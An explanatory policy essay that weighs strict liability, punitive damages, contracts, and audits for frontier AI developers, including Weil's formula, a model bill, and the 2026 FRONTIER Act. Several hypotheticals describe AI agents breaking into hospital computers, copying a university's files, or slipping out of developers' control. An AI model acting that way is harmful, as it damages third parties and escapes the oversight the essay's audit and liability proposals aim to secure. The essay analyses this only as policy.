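The four nonprofits, which include the consumer group Public Citizen, want a San Francisco court to halt the development of frontier AI by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. They aren't asking for compensation. They allege that the companies can't reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm.

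California's Unfair Competition Law suits this aim because private plaintiffs can use it to obtain an injunction, though not damages. An injunction could prevent a catastrophe that no developer could pay for. But a judge would have to decide how dangerous an unreleased technology is, and courts are badly placed to assess hidden dangers of this kind. Each private plaintiff must also first show that it has lost money or property because of the conduct it complains about, so the nonprofits couldn't rely on a general fear of catastrophe.

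Much of their evidence comes from the defendants' own words. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". These are predictions, not admissions of wrongdoing, but a company lawyer who saw them in a complaint might advise executives to make fewer of them. Anthropic has less freedom to stay silent in its stock market filings, because investors could sue it for leaving out a serious risk.

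## Could stronger liability replace audits of frontier AI developers?

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that lawsuits under existing liability law would keep AI safe better than new rules would. Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. Few precedents settle whether the developer or the business using an AI agent should pay when the agent does harm.

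Existing law is a poor test of whether stronger liability could replace audits, because a legislature could make developers pay far more than they do now. The law professor Gabriel Weil sets out one of the most detailed plans for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

### Damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil wants two changes to the law, one of which is strict liability for some kinds of harm done by AI. Under negligence, victims have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. There may be no such precaution if even the developer can't predict what its system will do, and courts don't count not building the system as one. Courts could adopt strict liability themselves by treating the training of unpredictable systems as abnormally dangerous, like storing explosives in a town, or a state legislature could require it.

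The other change deals with catastrophes that no developer could pay for. Since nobody can collect the money afterwards, Weil would have courts collect it beforehand, as punitive damages in smaller accidents with the same cause.

Suppose a developer releases a model with a hidden fault. The fault has a 10% chance of leading an AI agent to shut down a hospital's computers, which would do $50 million of harm. It also has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm, after which nobody collects damages. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 billion, but under ordinary law the developer expects to pay only $5 million, for the hospital.

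In its simplest form, Weil's formula divides the expected harm that nobody could collect, *U*, by the chance of the smaller accident, *q*:

punitive damages = *U*/*q*

In this example, the payment is $10 billion divided by 10%, or $100 billion. The developer has a 10% chance of owing it, so its expected payment rises to about $10 billion, which equals the whole expected harm. A developer that can pay $100 billion then has the right incentive to prevent a catastrophe whose harm would be many times what it could pay.

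The formula depends on how common such warning accidents are. If the chance of the hospital accident were 1%, the damages would have to be $1 trillion, which is more than a developer worth $900 billion could pay. Weil accepts that his plan wouldn't work well if warning accidents were rare, or if executives expected them to be.

A court would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the damages would fall from $100 billion to $10 billion, and the court would have no accident record to check either estimate against.

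American law is a further obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent bases them on harm that didn't occur. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this award would be 2,000 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his plan. Legislatures could also announce the rule before the first accident, which courts can't do.

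### Would developers suppress only the warnings?

A developer facing these damages could fix the fault or just stop it from causing small accidents. The table assumes that the court sets punitive damages at $100 billion whatever the developer does.

| Choice | Cost | Chance of hospital accident | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total cost | Society's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
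| Release the model as it is | $0 | 10% | 0.1% | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Block the agent from hospital computers | $100 million | 1% | 0.1% | $1.1 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Fix the fault | $3 billion | 1% | 0.01% | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |

The developer blocks the agent but does not fix the fault. The catastrophe is as likely as before, and the public is now much less likely to get a warning.

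Weil recognises the danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the smaller accident would also make the catastrophe less likely. Blocking the agent is the cheapest way to prevent the hospital accident, but it wouldn't make the catastrophe less likely. The hospital accident would therefore bring no punitive damages, and the developer would gain little by suppressing it. But the developer would also have no reason to fix the fault, unless the fault could cause other accidents that are harder to suppress. The court would have to work out which precautions prevent which accidents, mostly from the developer's own research.

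Such large damages would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. Much of what the public knows about the 2026 break-ins came from the developers, and a developer might disclose less if an admission could cost it $100 billion.

In addition to lawsuits, Weil suggests that legislatures consider requiring developers to carry liability insurance that increases with how dangerous their systems could be. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer to cover a model before training or releasing it. So a leading advocate of stronger AI liability would add a form of inspection, partly because some executives may underrate the risk.

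### A model bill for large disasters

Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a simpler form of strict liability. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published this model bill in July. It would apply when a model causes at least one of the following, in a single event or over any 12 months:

- 100 or more deaths
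- 500 or more serious injuries
- $1 billion or more in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect, and a developer couldn't argue that its model had acted on its own.

All the frontier developers that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable. Suppose a developer worth $900 billion publishes a model that anyone can download. Another frontier developer, worth $5 billion, modifies it, and the new version causes $200 billion of harm. Victims could collect the full amount from the richer developer, which could then try to recover a share from the other. The richer developer would therefore have to consider what others might do with its model. This liability would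 last five years after release and cover reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. Unlike shared residual liability, the rule wouldn't make unrelated rivals pay.

The bill would have the most effect on disasters that cost more than $1 billion but no more than the developers can pay. It would add little for costlier disasters, because the developers would already be bankrupt. It also doesn't try to collect anything before a disaster happens, as Weil would.

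The 12-month rule could make the bill apply more widely than the word "catastrophic" suggests. If a chatbot caused 100 separate suicides in a year, the bill might apply, and the families wouldn't have to prove that the chatbot's design was defective. They would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the deaths, which is the hardest part of their existing cases.

### Is negligence good enough?

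Unlike Weil, Ramakrishnan thinks courts could extend negligence to unpredictable AI behaviour by borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability. If a new car's brakes fail on the drive home, the buyer can often win without identifying the faulty part, because a new car's brakes don't normally fail unless something is wrong with the car. Similarly, if an AI agent did something that would be a crime for a person, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

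Ramakrishnan would also let victims recover economic and emotional losses when a model's behavior resembles serious human wrongdoing. Courts now often refuse such claims. Under this proposal, a university could sue if an AI agent copied its files, even if nothing was physically damaged.

The malfunction doctrine resolves part of Weil's objection, because a jury could find the developer careless without naming the precaution the developer had missed. But if the developer persuaded the jury that it had taken every reasonable precaution, it would owe the victim nothing, whereas under strict liability it would still have to pay.

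The dispute is also about benefits that developers don't receive. Suppose a model does $4 billion of harm even when its developer takes reasonable care. The table shows two versions of this case.

| Benefit to everyone, including the developer | Developer's profit before damages | Best for society | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $3 billion | Release | Developer releases | Developer doesn't release |
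| $3.5 billion | $3 billion | Don't release | Developer releases | Developer doesn't release |

Ramakrishnan worries more about the first case, in which strict liability keeps a valuable model off the market, and Weil about the second, in which a careful developer imposes more harm than its product is worth. Which rule is better depends partly on which case is more common. A model that helps scientists find medicines is probably closer to the first case, while a slightly better chatbot with a small chance of helping someone make a biological weapon might be closer to the second.

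In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, the policy writer Dean Ball also points out that American "strict" product liability is less strict than it sounds. Since 1998, influential guidance for judges has called for weighing the risks of a product's design against its usefulness, which is closer to a negligence test.

Neither side proposes a full replacement for inspection. Ramakrishnan wants the government, or credibly neutral experts, to have the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce their risks. He thinks no change in liability rules could remove this need, because liability itself discourages developers from looking for dangers.

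### Settling it by contract

Ball would leave most ordinary risks to contracts between developers and their customers. He imagines AI systems negotiating the terms within moments. A developer might offer a florist generous cover for an agent's mistakes, while a hospital, where mistakes do more harm, would have to bear more of the risk itself. In exchange for taking part, developers would be protected from tort claims.

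A contract could suit the florist better than a lawsuit, because the florist would know in advance how much it would receive. Customers could compare developers' terms, and a developer willing to promise more compensation would show some confidence in its product. Ball also wants developers to publish basic information about how they train and test their models, so customers can judge the risk.

Contracts do less for third parties, such as a hospital that loses its computers to someone else's AI agent, because they never had a chance to negotiate. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for them, but two companies have little reason to offer this unless the law requires it. The Future of Life Institute takes nearly the opposite view of contracts to Ball's. It complains that large developers use them to push liability onto smaller companies, and its bill would void any contract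 that makes others cover a frontier developer's losses.

Ball thinks liability of any kind only weakly encourages companies to guard against extreme risks, because managers tend to avoid thinking about them. He doesn't claim that contracts would prevent a catastrophe. For extreme risks, he would consider technical standards or a collective insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's.

### What a race does to the calculation

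Even managers who think hard about catastrophe may decide not to slow down. Suppose being the first to build a certain kind of AI system is worth $500 billion to a developer. Delaying the release for more safety work would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, but it would also lower the developer's chance of being first by 2 percentage points, which costs it $10 billion on average.

In general, the delay pays for the developer only if

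*E* > (*V* × *w*)/*r*

where *E* is its effective exposure, *V* the value of being first, *w* the loss in its chance of being first and *r* the fall in the chance of catastrophe. Here, *E* has to exceed $2 trillion. A developer worth $900 billion would save only $4.5 billion in expected losses, so it doesn't wait.

The delay would be well worth it for everyone else. If the catastrophe would do $16 trillion of harm, halving the risk is worth $80 billion. Society would lose little of the $10 billion, since most of the prize would go to a rival.

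The figures are worse if the catastrophe might destroy the legal system. No court could then order the developer to pay, so liability gives it no reason to prevent that outcome. If half of the reduction in risk came from making such catastrophes less likely, the developer's exposure to the other half would have to exceed $4 trillion. Executives would still fear for their own lives, but they may believe that a rival will take the same risk if they don't.

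The punitive damages Weil proposes would be due after a warning accident and before any catastrophe, which would help if the developer could pay them. But a 1% chance of $16 trillion in harm is an expected harm of $160 billion. If the chance of a warning accident were 10%, the punitive damages would be ten times that, or $1.6 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay either.

A safety rule that applies to every developer is an easier way to change the calculation, because none falls behind if all must do the same work before release. Suppose the delay then costs each developer only $1 billion in postponed revenue. Waiting is now worthwhile at any exposure above $200 billion, so even the existing threat of lawsuits might be enough to make a rich developer accept the rule. Each developer would still want to know that its rivals had done the work, which an outside auditor could verify. The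 rule would do much less if a serious competitor were in a country that didn't enforce it.

### Ordinary mistakes are a better case

The case for relying on firms' losses from failure is stronger for everyday AI errors. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one developer that sells access to its AI system to several competing businesses. In the paper's example, these are travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice, which loses the agencies money or damages their reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

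Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because each wants an advantage over the others. The developer, however, may spend too little. In an invented example, better training would cost the developer $3 million and save each of five agencies $1 million. If the developer could recover only 40% of those savings through higher fees, it would get back $2 million, so it doesn't do the training. Everyone would be better off if each agency paid the developer $700,000 to do it, but the agencies bargain with the developer separately.

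In the model, larger fines for accidents increase total spending on safety. An audited minimum standard also does if it is strict enough, although a very strict one might drive the developer out of the market. Making the developer liable as well as the agencies gives similar results, so which of them should pay for errors like these may matter less than it seems.

Tsoy assumes that audits work perfectly, which makes them look better than they are. The model's main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so spending more than the industry would like may still be too little for the public. Tsoy also deliberately excludes catastrophes from the model. The model supports using liability for frequent, modest errors that customers notice, where lawsuits and lost business already work fairly well in other industries.

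### What Congress is considering

American lawmakers have proposed some laws that would strengthen liability and others that would combine audits with limits on state law. The table lists the main proposals from 2026.

| Proposal | Main effect | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Trump America AI Act (March) | Duty on AI developers and users to prevent foreseeable harm | Senate discussion draft |
| Great American AI Act (June) | Audits, and a three-year block on state laws about AI development | House discussion draft |
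| FRONTIER Act (July) | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders and a block on some state laws | Introduced in the House |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (October) | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduced in the Senate |
| CLAIM Act (October) | Easier for third parties to sue developers | House draft |
| Anthropic's proposal (October) | Limits on when the government can act against a model | Draft reportedly shown to lawmakers |

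None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The Trump America AI Act would move AI regulation towards product liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It would override some state rules on AI but let states pass stronger protections. A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would cover both the developers and the operators of AI agents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). This bill might help victims of computer break-ins that the main hacking law doesn't clearly cover.

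Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the CLAIM Act on October 7. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would help people who were harmed by a developer's AI but had no dealings with the developer. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

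Trahan also worked with the Republican Jay Obernolte on the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, federal law would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft left common-law claims in place, according to a summary by Hujber, so victims could still have sued for negligence. But it might have stopped a state from passing a bill like the Future of Life Institute's.

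In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan's two proposals would combine audits from one bill with stronger lawsuits from the other.

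Anthropic's draft, as reported, mainly covers when the government can stop a model rather than who pays for harm. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) describes it as limiting government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics object that it would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. The FRONTIER Act has a similar limit. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The government couldn't use any other law to restrict a model on that ground.

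### How the FRONTIER Act's audits would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up two kinds of audit. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. The largest developers, those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion, would also need a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

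The developer would still choose and pay its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did when their auditors reported false readings. The bill includes some protection against this. The developer and auditor couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and pay for the yearly audit couldn't depend on the result. A verifier could lose its licence if it approved models that turned out to be too dangerous. The government could also order a new assessment to check an earlier one, much as researchers in Gujarat secretly repeated some of the measurements. But the government wouldn't assign the auditors or pay them from a central fund.

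Under the bill's loose standard, a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Read literally, this standard would pass a model with $100 billion of expected benefits and $50 billion of expected catastrophic harm, even if the developer had refused to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would halve the risk. A court deciding a negligence case would probably find that refusal unreasonable. Liability could therefore require more care than the audit, at least from a developer that could pay damages.

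The maximum fine would be $1 million a day for each violation. At that rate, the developer that gained $38 million by skipping a week of testing would lose money only if the violation lasted more than 38 days. Breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would fill one gap in California's law by requiring developers to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Under that rule, they might have had to report more of the 2026 break-ins. The bill would also block states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, including audits, so it would probably override Illinois's audit requirement. Ordinary state liability law would still apply. *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, by the advocacy group Americans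 for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticises the preemption and objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The objection about whistleblowers is serious because an employee may be the only person who knows what an auditor didn't see.

### Linking the audit to the damages

The FRONTIER Act would use audits alongside lawsuits. A legislature could also link the two, so that a developer's choice about audits affects what it pays after an accident. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more research into combining different approaches to liability for AI agents.

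One design would charge extra damages to a developer that had not hired an independent auditor. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $1 billion of harm, and an audit costs $15 million a year. Doubling the damages for unaudited developers adds $10 million a year to its expected damages, which is less than the cost of an audit, so it doesn't hire an auditor. Tripling them adds $20 million, so it does. The government doesn't have to require audits, and a small developer whose models could do little harm can reasonably go without one. But the extra damages add no incentive in the case of a catastrophe where ordinary damages would already bankrupt the developer.

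Another design would protect a developer from lawsuits if it passed an audit. Ball suggests that developers could either accept a regulator in return for complete or partial protection, or earn protection by following the industry's best practices. He prefers the second option in one respect, because a startup with a better idea could ignore the best practices and rely on its insurance. He also sees problems with both options, since politics can distort a regulator's decisions and courts tend to erode limits on liability over time.

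Complete protection from liability also removes the reason to do more than the auditor asks. Suppose an audited developer still has a 1% yearly chance of causing an accident that would do $10 billion of harm, and could afford to pay for that harm. For $30 million, it could halve the chance with a precaution the auditor doesn't require. This would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year, but the developer wouldn't have had to pay for any of that harm.

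| What passing the audit does | Developer's saving from the precaution | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Removes all liability | $0 | No |
| Halves the damages | $25 million | No |
| Removes only extra damages | $50 million | Yes |

The last row is equivalent to the first design. An audited developer pays for the harm it does, and an unaudited one pays extra. This keeps both incentives, and it looks like the better starting point unless courts make so many mistakes that ordinary damages would drive valuable products off the market.

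A law could also protect developers from liability without requiring an audit. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give developers conditional immunity when a professional, such as a doctor, makes an error while using their AI, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The immunity would not cover fraud. Someone would still have to judge whether the AI was good enough for the doctor's work.

Any reward for passing an audit makes a dishonest pass more valuable. In the last example, complete protection from liability is worth $100 million a year to the developer, which gives it a strong reason to look for an undemanding auditor. The auditor therefore needs something to lose. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier could lose its licence, but victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This limit on lawsuits may be necessary to persuade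 anyone to take the job, since a verifier with a few hundred employees could never pay for a catastrophe. The bill leaves the developer fully liable. If a later law also protected developers that passed, victims of a careless audit could usually collect from neither the developer nor the verifier.
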